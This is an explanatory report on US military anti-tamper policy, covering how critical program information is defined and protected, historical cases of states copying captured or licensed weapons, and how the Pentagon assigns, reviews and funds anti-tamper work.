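# Anti-Tamper Programs for Military Hardware and Software, and What They Would Do Against a Capable AI

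## What is military anti-tamper, and what is it meant to prevent?

Anti-tamper is engineering that protects a weapon's secrets from people who possess the weapon. A state that has bought, captured or stolen a missile may want to copy it, build a defence against it or change what it does, and each of these starts with finding out how the missile works. Anti-tamper measures are meant to prevent that or, failing that, to make it slow and expensive. The US Department of Defense has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999, and the Secretary of the Air Force is in charge of it for all the armed services.

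Most details of anti-tamper measures are secret. US officials acknowledge that their weapons carry them but do not say how they work. Huber and Scott (1999) explained the secrecy in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, an early public guide for managers of weapon programs. They wrote that many techniques are "fragile" because an adversary who learns which one protects a given part has a head start on beating it.

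The department has had two names since September 2025, when President Trump signed an order making "Department of War" its secondary title, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The legal name did not change. The House passed a bill in July 2026 to change it, but in late October the order was still the only basis for the new title, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). The anti-tamper policies use the name Department of Defense.

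### What counts as the secret

*Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the Department of Defense directive better known as 5200.47E, contains the current definition of anti-tamper: systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation of CPI in U.S. defense systems". CPI stands for critical program information, though the name is misleading. Exploitation means using an item to copy, counter or alter it. The definition applies to the versions of a system that US forces keep as well as those for export.

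The Department of Defense's companion instruction, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines critical program information as the elements of a US capability that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. Standard examples are software algorithms and specific pieces of hardware, which may be on the weapon or on its training or maintenance equipment.

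Much information that sounds secret does not count as critical program information. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide for the department's purchasing staff, excludes target locations, known weaknesses of the system, and commercial products that a program bought and did not modify. A production method may well qualify if it is unique to US government or industry, no other method achieves the same result, and the system's performance depends on it.

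Officials have had trouble keeping the term "critical program information" (CPI) to one meaning. Randy Woods, then the Pentagon's director for systems security engineering and anti-tamper, briefed industry on the problem two years running. Woods (2022), in *Critical Program Information Identification*, set out three definitions in use at the same time, two of them broad enough to cover any element of a program whose loss would shorten a weapon's useful life or force a change of direction. Woods (2023), in *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*, found the term in more than 100 department and service documents, some with definitions that traced back to neither the 2008 nor the 2015 wording. The 2015 definition was meant to be narrower, covering only the technical advantage that is physically on the system, where somebody could take it apart. The definition matters because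 the label determines where the money goes. The contractors' association that had raised the issue complained that every dollar spent on protecting old technology comes out of new capability.

### A missile with a secret in its nose

Suppose the United States sells an ally a missile with an ordinary airframe and motor. The missile's advantage comes from the software in its seeker, the sensor and processor in the nose that find and follow the target. This software distinguishes a real aircraft from the false signals the aircraft sends out to confuse the missile.

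Huber and Scott opened their guide with a story much like this. An uncrewed aircraft comes down in enemy territory with an undamaged air-to-air missile in its weapons bay. Special algorithms in the missile's processor help it overcome enemy jamming. If the enemy downloads them, it can update its jammers, and the air superiority of the past few days may be lost.

Programmers write software as source code, which is text with readable names and comments. A compiler turns that text into a binary, the sequence of instructions that a processor runs, and most of what helps a human reader is lost. A missile carries only the binary. The software in its seeker is firmware, which is software that a device stores to control its own hardware. Anyone who wants the seeker's algorithm must extract the binary from the hardware and work it out from the instructions. Working out the design of a finished product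 by examining it is called reverse engineering.

Anti-tamper should impede three things that can follow, some of which are harder for an adversary than others. Developing a countermeasure is the easiest. A rival air force that knows how a missile's seeker recognises a decoy can design a better decoy without building its own missile.

The seller of a missile intends the buyer to use it, but not to learn how to make another. A country needs factories and engineers to benefit from this kind of unintended technology transfer, so US intelligence agencies rate each country's ability to absorb a technology, along with its competence and level of interest, when they assess the risk to a weapon program.

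Alteration means changing the system itself. The buyer might remove a restriction that the seller built into the missile's software, or adapt the missile to a launcher that the sale did not cover. In 1999, Huber and Scott listed defeating a technology, improving on it and transferring it as motives, but not alteration. By 2015 the official definition included alteration, but only "due to reverse engineering". On a plain reading, that means changes by someone who has first worked out how the system functions. It probably doesn't cover someone who alters a weapon with a stolen password and a legitimate maintenance tool.

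### Deter, impede, detect, respond

The directive also commits the department to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" the exploitation of critical program information, using a mix of protections that includes anti-tamper "when warranted". On the program's website, the Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* explains each verb in a line.

To deter is to discourage an attempt. A laboratory with two captured missiles may decide not to open them if it expects to ruin both and learn nothing. To impede is to slow an attempt down. A missile's seeker might store its program in encrypted form, on a chip with a coating that makes it hard to open without damage. To detect is to identify tampering, as when a circuit inside the seeker registers that someone has opened the housing. To respond is to act on the detection, with what the website describes as "an action or a penalty". The seeker might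 erase the key that decrypts its program, which engineers call zeroization, and the laboratory would be left with a chip full of unreadable data.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's policy chief also modifies the department's international policy, where appropriate, after tamper events that the Air Force has identified. An ally that opened a missile's seeker might therefore have more trouble arranging its next purchase.

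None of this amounts to a promise that the secret stays safe for good. Huber and Scott wrote flatly that no technique is foolproof, and suggested overlapping layers for that reason. What matters in practice is how long the protection holds compared with how long the secret is worth keeping. They gave the case of a custom chip that commercial products will match within three to five years. Heavy protection makes little sense there, because an adversary can soon buy the equivalent on the open market. They put a price on the time as well. A program with a $50 million development budget might balk at paying $10 million for five years of protection, while a larger program that gets ten years for the same money has a much better bargain. (The figures are illustrations, not data from real programs.)

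### How the missile gets to the wrong bench

The United States gives up physical control of a missile when it sells it abroad. The directive covers sales from the US government to another government, known as foreign military sales, as well as sales by a manufacturer directly to a foreign customer, transfers of surplus equipment and joint programs with allies. Even a buyer that isn't hostile may be curious about the technology, careless with it, or have a spy in its own air force. One of the two policies that the department set out in the directive is to support these sales while keeping the technology safe. Huber and Scott likewise saw that protecting a weapon lets the United States export it with more confidence.

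Other losses happen without the owner's consent. Huber and Scott cited the 1995 shootdown of Captain Scott O'Grady's F-16 over Bosnia and warned that nobody can rely on a crash to destroy the sensitive parts. They argued that in most cases the owner has to assume the enemy has learned all there was to learn. Equipment can also be lost by accident, as when their fictional aircraft crashes after a probable engine failure. Theft is another risk, and they did not expect espionage to fade with the Soviet Union.

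The department calls the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the finished item "exposure." According to the Defense Acquisition University, programs should assume the highest exposure level, the one that applies to exported items, unless they can show otherwise. So engineers designing a missile should start by assuming that a foreign government will one day own one, even if nobody yet plans to sell it.

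Whatever the route, the missile ends up in a laboratory outside US control. Woods called the threat "hands-on". The people examining the missile work for a state and have instruments and training. The department measures threat by an adversary's interest and skill. They also have time, because the owner cannot walk in and stop them. If they have several missiles, they can destroy one to learn how to handle the next.

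They lack the design files, the source code and the cryptographic keys. This is a fairly safe inference from how the department divides its protective work. Design files sit on the computers of the government and its contractors, where classification rules and cyber defences protect them, not the missile's housing. If spies have already copied those files, protecting the seeker keeps much less secret.

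### Holding the weapon, or reaching it over a network

The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) divides the work this way, with anti-tamper as one entry in a larger scheme. The right-hand column below adds the invented missile as an example.

| What needs protecting | Typical measures | Goal | In the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the program and on the system | Classification, information security, cybersecurity | Keep it from adversaries who would collect or disrupt it | Design files and source code on a contractor's computers |
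| Technology, meaning critical program information | Export control, anti-tamper, design features that make export safer | Prevent compromise or loss of the technology | The algorithm in the seeker |
| Components that the mission depends on | Software and hardware assurance, supply-chain checks, anti-counterfeit work | Protect them from malicious exploitation | An ordinary flight computer |

Woods matched anti-tamper to the threat of reverse engineering, and component protection to the threat of malicious insertion, in which someone slips harmful code or parts into a system. The two efforts overlap only partly. For example, a maintenance tester may hold a secret algorithm that the missile doesn't need in order to fly. The flight computer may contain nothing a rival would want to copy, but corrupting it would make the missile fail.

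In the 2023 briefing, Woods also distinguished protections by where the technology is. During development, cyber and information controls protect it, along with physical and personnel security. Once the technology is in a system outside US control, the protections are cyber protections built into that system, closer monitoring of how the buyer uses it, and anti-tamper. His example was a type of chip that engineers configure after manufacture by loading a design onto it from a computer through a programming device. The secret may be on the computer, in the programming device and on the chip, but only the copy on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper.

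So the laboratory that holds the missile has to get past whatever protections its designers put around that chip. A network attacker may never touch the missile, and may instead go after the contractor's computer, the maintenance equipment or the launcher that passes data to the missile. He may not need to understand the seeker's algorithm either, if he only wants the missile to fail or follow a false command. Defence against him falls largely to cybersecurity and to cyber resilience, a system's capacity to withstand an attack and still do its job. A capable AI could serve as a tool for laboratory analysts who have already extracted the binary, or it could operate on the network without access to a missile.

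## What happened when states copied weapons they had acquired?

The Soviet Union copied an American bomber in the 1940s after an emergency landing, and around 1960 it copied an American missile recovered from a battlefield. In the 2000s China developed its own version of a Russian fighter that it had bought and was assembling under licence. Both American weapons predate US anti-tamper policy by decades, and there is no public account of what protection, if any, Russia built into the fighter.

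All three cases involve copying, partly because copies are easy to see. A state may fly a copied bomber at a parade, but it has good reason to hide that it has learned to jam a captured missile. Public history therefore includes too little about countermeasures to be a reliable guide to the danger.

Copying a weapon may depend less on secrets than it seems to. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that copiers today struggle mostly because they lack factories, skilled people and experience. If they are right, anti-tamper often guards secrets that a thief could not have used.

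### The bomber that Stalin ordered copied

On 29 July 1944 a damaged American B-29 landed at Vladivostok. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and the United States had twice refused to supply it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was allied with the United States against Germany but neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the aircraft and refused to give it back. By the end of the year it had three flyable B-29s and the wreckage of a fourth. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the USSR*, estimates in early 1945 put the whole Soviet air force at 32 serviceable four-engine bombers, all of an outdated type. A Soviet pilot called the B-29s a "gift from God".

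The designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on a strategic bomber, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the American B-29. His engineers took one apart, used another for flight tests and kept the third intact for reference. *Soviet Bull*, an article in the Kaiserslautern American, a newspaper for the US military community in Germany, reports that teams measured, numbered and photographed 105,000 parts, and that 1,000 draftsmen turned the results into 40,000 drawings. The parts then went out to 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories. Anyone who missed a deadline had to explain himself to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief.

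The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, less than two years after the order. That August, three of the bombers flew over an air show outside Moscow, and Western observers took them for the three interned B-29s until a fourth appeared. Soviet factories built 847 before production ended in 1952. Many of the details emerged only after the Cold War, when the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum investigated for 12 years with Russian help, CBS News reported in 2001.

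The Tu-4 was a very close copy of the B-29. The prototype weighed about 340 kilograms more, a difference of less than one percent, and Tupolev's engineers needed a general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. But they could not, or chose not to, copy everything. Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses, none of which matched the American skin, so engineers had to recalculate the structure around the sheet available. They fitted heavier Soviet guns. They also replaced the device that identifies an aircraft to friendly forces, because an American one would have been useless to Soviet air defences.

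The engine was Soviet too. It came from a line of engines that began in the 1930s with a smaller American one, which the Soviet Union built under licence. By 1945 the Soviets had enough experience with such engines that they did not need to copy the B-29's. They learned a good deal from the B-29, but they could turn what they learned into a bomber so quickly because they already had an aircraft industry and because Stalin assigned much of the country's manufacturing to the job.

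Anti-tamper could have done very little to stop the Soviets from copying the B-29. Engineers can measure a wing, and a laboratory can work out what an alloy contains. The aircraft had no software. The most likely candidates for protection were the bombing radar and the computers that aimed its remote-controlled guns, but those computers were electromechanical, and a patient engineer could trace how they worked by hand. A protective casing around each would have slowed the copying of only those parts by some amount.

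### A missile that did not explode

The Sidewinder is an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft. It was first used in combat in 1958, when China was shelling islands held by Taiwan. Taiwan's American-built fighters had trouble with Chinese MiG-17s, which could fly higher, so the United States secretly fitted some of the Taiwanese fighters with Sidewinders. On 24 September these fighters shot down several MiGs with the missiles, the first time a guided missile fired from one aircraft had destroyed another. By the usual account, one Sidewinder lodged in a MiG without exploding, and the pilot landed with it. After some argument, China passed a captured missile to the Soviet Union.

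The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1961, about three years after the battle. It had the Sidewinder's dimensions, heat-seeking method and general layout. It also had the same small wheels on the tail fins, which spin in the passing air and act like gyroscopes to keep the missile steady. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer who later led work on Soviet air-to-air missiles, compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in missile building. The Soviets had been developing their own missiles, and they learned from the Sidewinder that a much simpler design would work.

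China had the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did, but took about a decade longer to field a copy. Its version, the PL-2, entered service in the 1970s, and Chinese engineers worked from the Soviet K-13 instead of the American original. China's break with Moscow and the Cultural Revolution complicate the comparison, but the Soviet Union also had the stronger missile industry.

The Sidewinder's cleverness was mostly in its nose, where a spinning mirror passed heat from the target to a detector, and vacuum-tube circuits turned the signal into steering commands. All of this was physical, so an engineer who opened the missile could see how it was done. Designers could have sealed the circuits in resin, or arranged for the detector to break when somebody removed it. That might have cost the Soviets months, or a few more missiles. (They didn't have many to spare.)

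Anti-tamper protection would work better on a modern missile. The body, fins and motor would be as visible as they were in 1958, but firmware would do most of the seeker's signal processing, and designers can encrypt firmware. Even then, a laboratory that got the seeker running might learn something useful without opening the missile, by showing the seeker different heat sources and watching which ones it follows. To prevent that, designers would have to stop the seeker from working outside an authorised launcher, in addition to hiding its code.

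### The fighter that China bought, then built, then changed

China began buying the Su-27, a Russian heavy fighter, in the early 1990s. In the middle of the decade, Russia licensed China to assemble 200 more at a factory in Shenyang, in a deal worth about $2.5 billion. Russia would supply the aircraft as kits, along with the engines, radar and other electronics. China called its version the J-11, and the first one flew in 1998. According to Gilli and Gilli, Russian experts also trained Chinese workers to assemble the aircraft and make some of the key materials.

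China stopped taking the kits in 2004, after about 100 aircraft. The Shenyang company was already working on the J-11B, which looks almost the same from the outside but is quite different inside. Dividing the aircraft by where each part came from makes the dispute easier to understand.

| Part of the J-11B | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Right to assemble the Su-27, with training and kits | Licensed from Russia, for 200 aircraft |
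| Airframe of the new version | Copied from the Su-27, with Chinese changes to materials and structure, outside the licence |
| Radar, cockpit electronics and missiles | Chinese |
| Engine (the WS-10) | Chinese, but based partly on the CFM56, a Franco-American airliner engine |

Russian officials complained that China had broken its licence agreement for the Su-27 by building an unauthorised copy, the J-11B, and feared that China would sell it abroad in competition with Russian aircraft. In December 2008 the two governments signed an agreement on protecting intellectual property in military cooperation. China explained that the licensed Su-27, which was mainly for fighting other aircraft, no longer met its needs. In 2010 Zhang Xinguo, a deputy president of the state company that owns the Shenyang factory, said nobody could call the J-11B just a copy, comparing it to mobile phones, which look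 alike but differ inside.

Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different parts of the aircraft. China had taken an airframe it had no right to produce on its own terms, but it had also replaced most of the equipment a modern fighter depends on.

The engine was the hardest part to copy. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that at one stage the Chinese engines needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, compared with 400 for the engines in the Su-27. American sources said some variants of the Chinese aircraft were in serious trouble, with several crash landings. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, a heavily upgraded relative of the fighter it had copied. Gilli and Gilli treat this as a sign that China still couldn't build anything as good, but they acknowledge that they don't know why it bought them. China may simply have wanted to study the newer engine and radar.

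Later production makes the case look less like a failure. Chinese media reported that factories made 266 of the engines for the J-11 between 2010 and 2012. Versions of the engine now power most of China's front-line fighters, including the J-20 stealth fighter. By 2026 China had built about 440 J-11s of all versions and at least as many J-16s, a strike fighter developed from the J-11.

Anti-tamper could not have protected the airframe, because Russia had sold China the means to make it. It could have protected the software in the radar and the flight and mission computers, but it is hard to say whether that would have changed anything. China fitted its own radar and electronics and wanted them to work with its own missiles, so it had a reason to replace the Russian equipment even if it could read all the code. Nobody has shown publicly whether Chinese engineers tried to extract the Russian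 software, or what they found. Russia clearly did delay China in a much more old-fashioned way, by delivering finished engines without teaching China to make them.

### Why a copier needs more than the weapon

In their article, Gilli and Gilli respond to the idea that countries that start late have an advantage because they can borrow what others have paid to invent. They accept that this used to work, and give the example of HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

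"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that copying a foreign design is worthwhile only if a state can cheaply acquire the means to use it and the know-how comes with it. Both have become less likely as weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every part has to work with the others.

To use a design, a state needs resources such as laboratories, machine tools, test ranges and people who have done similar work, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. A century ago much of this capacity was general-purpose, and Rolls-Royce could move from cars to reliable aircraft engines within a year. Today the requirements are much more specific. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring run by John Walker, an American naval officer, how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines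 were not accurate enough to make them.

The know-how is largely tacit, meaning people learn it from experience and cannot write it all down. Even its owners can lose it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in its own nuclear warheads, because the staff had left and few records survived. It eventually succeeded after ten years and more than $90 million. The United States had a similar problem with the F-22 stealth fighter. Production ended in 2011, and restarting it would have cost about $10 billion, according to an estimate the Air Force requested six years later.

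Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22. China had examined an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, and its hackers had stolen large quantities of design data. It began the J-20 in the late 1990s, but the aircraft entered service only in 2017, with stopgap engines and faults in its flight-control software. They estimate that copying made the J-20 just 14 to 20 percent cheaper than the F-22. That seems too low, because their own prices, $100 million to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent. Even 30 percent is modest for so much borrowing, though the J-20 price is an outsiders' guess.

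### How the argument fares against the three cases

The Tu-4 fits the argument fairly well. An industrial state copied a complicated machine in two years, at a time when Gilli and Gilli would expect that to be possible, and it relied on its own engine experience for the hardest part. But the project also shows a weakness in treating absorptive capacity as something a country either has or lacks, because a state can build up that capacity by copying. Soviet factories learned to produce new alloys and equipment because they had to copy the B-29, and that experience became the basis of the Soviet strategic bomber program.

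China has done something similar on a larger scale. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), by MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to the absorption of foreign technology, but notes that advanced systems are difficult to copy. Gilli and Gilli claim only that China cannot catch up quickly or cheaply, not that it must fail. The J-11B supports this claim, since the difficulty of making engines delayed China by perhaps a decade but did not stop it.

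Robert Farley, a political scientist, raised a different objection in an exchange with them. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019) argues that they say little about the arms trade, in which governments deliberately hand over technology along with the weapons. The J-11B began this way. Part of their argument also does not apply to such deals, because a Russian instructor can teach a Chinese factory worker know-how that nobody could steal from a blueprint. Anti-tamper has no effect on this teaching either, so an exporter that wants to keep such knowledge has to leave it out of the contract.

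### Does stolen software need a factory?

Engines and airframes are the best evidence for Gilli and Gilli's view, and anti-tamper cannot hide much of either. It can hide software, and here their critics have a reasonable reply. Gilli and Gilli quote Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who argued that computer and software capabilities spread easily because they "do not require a huge industrial capacity to exploit". They also quote Michael Horowitz, who warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on the commercial sector. A program is a string of numbers that can be copied exactly, without the milling to a fraction of a millimetre that Soviet factories needed to copy hardware.

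Gilli and Gilli think software makes copying harder. The F-4, a 1958 fighter, ran on about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. An engineer can infer a lot from the shape of a wing, because air obeys the same laws everywhere, but nothing comparable reveals how a program works. The program also has to fit the hardware around it exactly, and a fault can bring down the aircraft. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they blame flight-control software for several fatal accidents involving the J-15, a Chinese naval fighter copied from a Russian design. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) includes a similar judgement about China's J-35, that it reproduces features of the F-35 but puts hardware ahead of the software that lets American aircraft adapt.

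This evidence is mostly about how hard it is to write software or make it work in a new aircraft. It doesn't settle what a state can do with finished software extracted from a weapon, and neither do the three cases. The weapons copied as the Tu-4 and the K-13 had no software, and the J-11B's builders replaced the Russian electronics.

How much manufacturing a copier needs probably depends on what it wants to build. Suppose a laboratory extracts the code from the seeker of the missile in the earlier example. To build the same missile and run the code unchanged, it needs the same sensor and a processor that behaves the same way, so it needs a factory. If it already makes missiles, it could take the method for telling an aircraft from a decoy and write its own version, which requires good programmers and plenty of testing but much less manufacturing. It could also use the code to design a better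 decoy, which requires no missile factory.

Gilli and Gilli say little about using acquired weapons to develop countermeasures. They acknowledge that countermeasures can be very effective, but say that they only cancel an opponent's advantage and do not give a country the aircraft or submarines it needs to become a great power. That limit is sensible for a study of rising states, but the omission matters to someone deciding whether to protect a seeker, because countermeasures depend least on tacit knowledge and factories.

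They also considered whether computers could supply the missing experience, and concluded that artificial intelligence could complement human intuition but not replace it. They wrote that in 2019, before AI systems could do much useful work on software. Their examples concern the design of whole aircraft. With the F/A-18, for instance, simulation failed to predict a fault, and engineers had to find a fix through ground and flight tests. Working out what a piece of extracted code does is a narrower task, and much more of it can be done on a computer.

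## Who runs the US program, and how does a weapon get its protection?

The Secretary of the Air Force runs the anti-tamper program under the supervision of an under secretary at the Pentagon. The office buying a weapon decides what in it needs protecting and how, and outside specialists then check those decisions.

### From a memorandum to a directive

The policy began on 4 February 1999 with a memorandum from the under secretary then in charge of weapons buying. A second memorandum followed on 5 January 2001, and that year the Air Force became the Defense Department's executive agent for anti-tamper. On 4 September 2015, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed Directive 5200.47E, which cancelled both memoranda.

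The changes of 2018 and 2020 mostly concern who oversees the Air Force. In 2018 the Department of Defense split the under secretary's office into one for research and engineering and another for acquisition and sustainment. That August it put the acquisition and sustainment office in charge of the directive. In December 2020 it moved the directive to research and engineering, citing an official's email as the authority. The rest of the text is unchanged and still assigns the oversight duties to the under secretary whose office no longer exists.

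Readers therefore have to work out which successor has each duty, which isn't always obvious. For example, under the directive, the under secretary who oversees anti-tamper gives strategic guidance on it as chairman of a committee on stealth technology. The department now lists its stealth policy under acquisition and sustainment, so the official who oversees anti-tamper may no longer chair that committee.

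In August 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list of directives still had the directive's 2015 text with the December 2020 change. The department had also not reissued Instruction 5200.39, which covers critical program information (CPI), by early September 2026, according to the matching *DoW Issuances* list of instructions. It published a new edition of its instruction on mission-critical components in February 2024, so it has updated its rules against malicious insertion more recently than its rules against reverse engineering.

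In the 2023 briefing, Woods also listed two responsibilities that Instruction 5200.39 does not assign to anyone: removing or revalidating critical program information once a program has identified it, and identifying it when the department transfers technology. Both gaps remain in the current text. A program can reassess its own list, but without a clear duty to remove old entries, it may keep paying to protect something that rivals can already buy.

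### Who does what

The table shows the main duties under the Department of Defense directive, with the current under secretary in place of the abolished one.

| Office | Anti-tamper duties |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Sets policy, oversees the executive agent, approves the strategy for developing new protections |
| Secretary of the Air Force, as executive agent | Writes technical guidance, compares protection across the department, trains staff, makes sure that suitable technology is available |
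| Army, Navy, Air Force and defence agencies | Each runs its own anti-tamper office, decides what its weapons need, and builds and tests the protection |
| National Security Agency | Recommends tools and technologies, and checks the cryptography |
| Under Secretary for Intelligence | Supplies intelligence about people who might tamper with US weapons |
| Under Secretary for Policy | Makes sure that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before export |

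The National Security Agency, the US government's authority on codes, has to confirm that a weapon's cryptography is as strong as its required level of anti-tamper. The Air Force has to confirm the same match from the anti-tamper side. Both checks make sense because each kind of protection depends on the other. If a missile's seeker has a housing that is very hard to open but an encryption key that is easy to guess, a laboratory can read the software as soon as it obtains a copy. Strong encryption doesn't help much either if the laboratory can take the key from an unprotected chip.

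The Air Force, as executive agent, has less power over the other services than its title suggests. It writes guidance, analyses the other services' plans and advises senior officials. It also tells the official who approves a program, in writing, whether the anti-tamper plan is adequate. Neither the directive nor the instruction gives it a general power to halt an Army program with a weak plan. It has more power over exports, where it must confirm, together with the under secretary for policy and the service concerned, that the weapon meets the requirements.

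### Following a missile through the process

Suppose the Army is developing the missile from the earlier example, with its main secret in the seeker software.

The program office first decides what counts as critical program information. Engineers do this with specialists in intelligence, security, cybersecurity, anti-tamper and the disclosure of information to foreign governments. The seeker's algorithm is "organic" if this program created it. If the missile also uses a signal processor from an existing Navy missile, any secret in that processor is "inherited". The Army has to protect that secret too, even though another program owns it.

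The program manager approves the list, which is then included in the program protection plan and its anti-tamper appendix. These go to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program may move to its next phase. The program also enters the information in the Acquisition Security Database, according to the Defense Acquisition University. The department wants programs to do this early and to review the list whenever the design changes, since a new version of the seeker may contain a new secret.

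Next, the program judges the consequence of compromise, which the instruction defines as the damage to the US military advantage and the time and money the United States would need to regain it. For the seeker, the program would estimate how many more missiles would miss if a rival learned the method, and how long a different method would take to develop. If programmers could write and test a replacement in six months, the consequence would be lower than if the Army needed a new sensor and had to refit every missile.

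The program also has to judge exposure, which depends mainly on where and how US forces will use the weapon. The Army may fire the missile over enemy territory but keep a maintenance tester containing the same algorithm in a US depot. Losing either would reveal the same secret, but the missile is much more likely to be lost. A plan to sell the tester abroad would increase the tester's exposure.

The program then chooses protections to match the consequence, the exposure and the threat. These need not include anti-tamper, but every acquisition program and foreign sale that involves critical program information still needs a validated anti-tamper plan, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency* (2019), a budget document. So the Army may conclude that the tester's secret doesn't need special hardware, but it should have to defend that choice to reviewers.

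The plan grows with the program. It covers:

- the critical program information, how serious its loss would be, and the protection level
- the general concept for protecting it
- the chosen protections and how engineers will build them in
- how evaluators will test the result
- how the program will manage cryptographic keys

Not all of these apply at the start, when the design may be little more than a concept. The public can read this list but not a model plan, because the format is on a website that requires a department identity card. An older template for the wider protection plan, the *PPP Outline and Guidance* (2011), is public and has separate headings for inherited information, organic information and protection across programs.

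The department limits knowledge of its special access programs to a short list of people, and weapons in these programs go through a modified version of the process. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2022) exempts them from writing a program protection plan, but not an anti-tamper plan. It also assigns review of Air Force anti-tamper plans to the service's own special programs office.

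Once engineers have built the protection, the directive requires each service to evaluate it independently of the program, to verify that it meets both the program's requirements and the department's. In practice, the missile's developers do not evaluate their own work, but the Army still has a stake in the result because it evaluates its own missile. The Air Force tries to keep standards consistent by writing the guidelines and managing the money for evaluations.

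Outside experts do some of the work. In its 2010 budget request, the Air Force set aside $0.81 million each for the Army, Navy and Air Force to verify and validate protection, and $0.72 million for Sandia, a US national laboratory. The U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2009) also allotted Sandia about half of a separate $5.7 million for anti-tamper assessments. Evaluators tested the protections, but their findings, including how long the protections lasted, are not public.

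If the Army later wants to sell the missile abroad, the policy under secretary and the Air Force check that the missile meets its anti-tamper requirements. Other reviews cover whether a buyer may have the technology. When the Air Force is the seller, for example, a program manager also has to assess whether the buyer can protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the United States does. That assessment covers a different risk from anti-tamper, because a government that guards its missiles well against thieves may still open one itself.

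### When two weapons share a secret

Horizontal protection is the department's term for protecting similar critical information consistently across different programs. Without it, the Navy might use the same seeker algorithm as the Army in a missile with much weaker protection. A foreign laboratory would then buy, steal or recover the Navy's missile instead of the Army's, and the money the Army spent on protection would be wasted.

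The Acquisition Security Database is supposed to make such mismatches visible. Programs record their critical information in it and search it for technology like their own. The Air Force then compares anti-tamper plans from across the department. If it finds a problem, it tells both the officials in charge of the programs and a committee drawn from the services, which also deals with stealth.

Protection can be consistent without being identical. The instruction ties the level of protection to exposure, consequence and threat, so a radar that never leaves a US base could reasonably have less than a missile with the same algorithm. This flexibility saves money, but it also lets programs dispute how much protection they need. The Navy could claim that its missile is less exposed because ships will fire it over open water, where it would sink. If the Navy were wrong, the Army would bear part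 of the risk.

The comparison also depends on what each program records. If the Army calls an algorithm critical and the Navy does not, the database may never show that they share it. The department therefore also wants "horizontal identification", a consistent decision across programs about what counts as critical. The competing definitions that Woods found make this harder. So do special access programs, because their own secrecy rules take precedence over the instruction until the department lowers their classification.

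### What the Air Force's budget line pays for

The Air Force research budget lists the executive agent's funding as program element 0605024F. The Air Force explains this line to Congress in yearly documents such as the U.S. Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2005). The figures below for years up to 2020 come from that document and its 2009, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2019 successors. The 2026 figure comes from *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a page on HigherGov, a commercial site that compiles budget data.

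| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 8.5 |
| 2008 | 12.4 |
| 2010 | 45.8 |
| 2012 | 35.2 |
| 2014 | 25.7 |
| 2016 | 25.9 |
| 2018 | 37.3 |
| 2020 (request) | 47.2 |
| 2026 (request) | 63.0 |

The early growth surprised Air Force planners, who in February 2005 had expected to need about $8 million in 2010. The budget line for that year came to almost six times that. Most of the rise was in technology development, which grew from $1.6 million in 2008 to $34.3 million in the 2010 request. The Air Force wanted protections that used less power, took up less space and were harder for a foreign state's reverse engineers to notice. It also needed more reviewers because the work of checking plans had been increasing since 2003.

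By 2020 the emphasis in the budget had shifted, at least on paper. Of the $47.2 million requested, $36.0 million was under a single heading that covered evaluations, vulnerability assessments, laboratories, training and some technical development. Another $6.1 million was for management. The remaining $5.1 million was for technology the Air Force was developing for its own weapons, which was in the same budget line even though it wasn't part of the department-wide work.

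These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real increase since 2010 is smaller than it looks and may be close to zero. The 2026 request is also small by the standards of weapons buying, at less than half the price of one F-22.

The budget line covers only part of what the United States spends on anti-tamper. The directive makes each service responsible for planning, designing and installing protection in its own weapons, so the Army would pay for its missile's protected seeker. The Army and Navy also have separate lines for developing the technology, according to two HigherGov pages, both titled *Anti-Tamper Technology Support*. The Navy's line pays for testing and maturing early-stage projects. The Air Force classifies the detailed breakdown of its contracts and their dates. A reader can tell roughly how much the department spends on supervising and developing anti-tamper, but not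 how much it spends on protecting weapons.

### The pressure to sell faster

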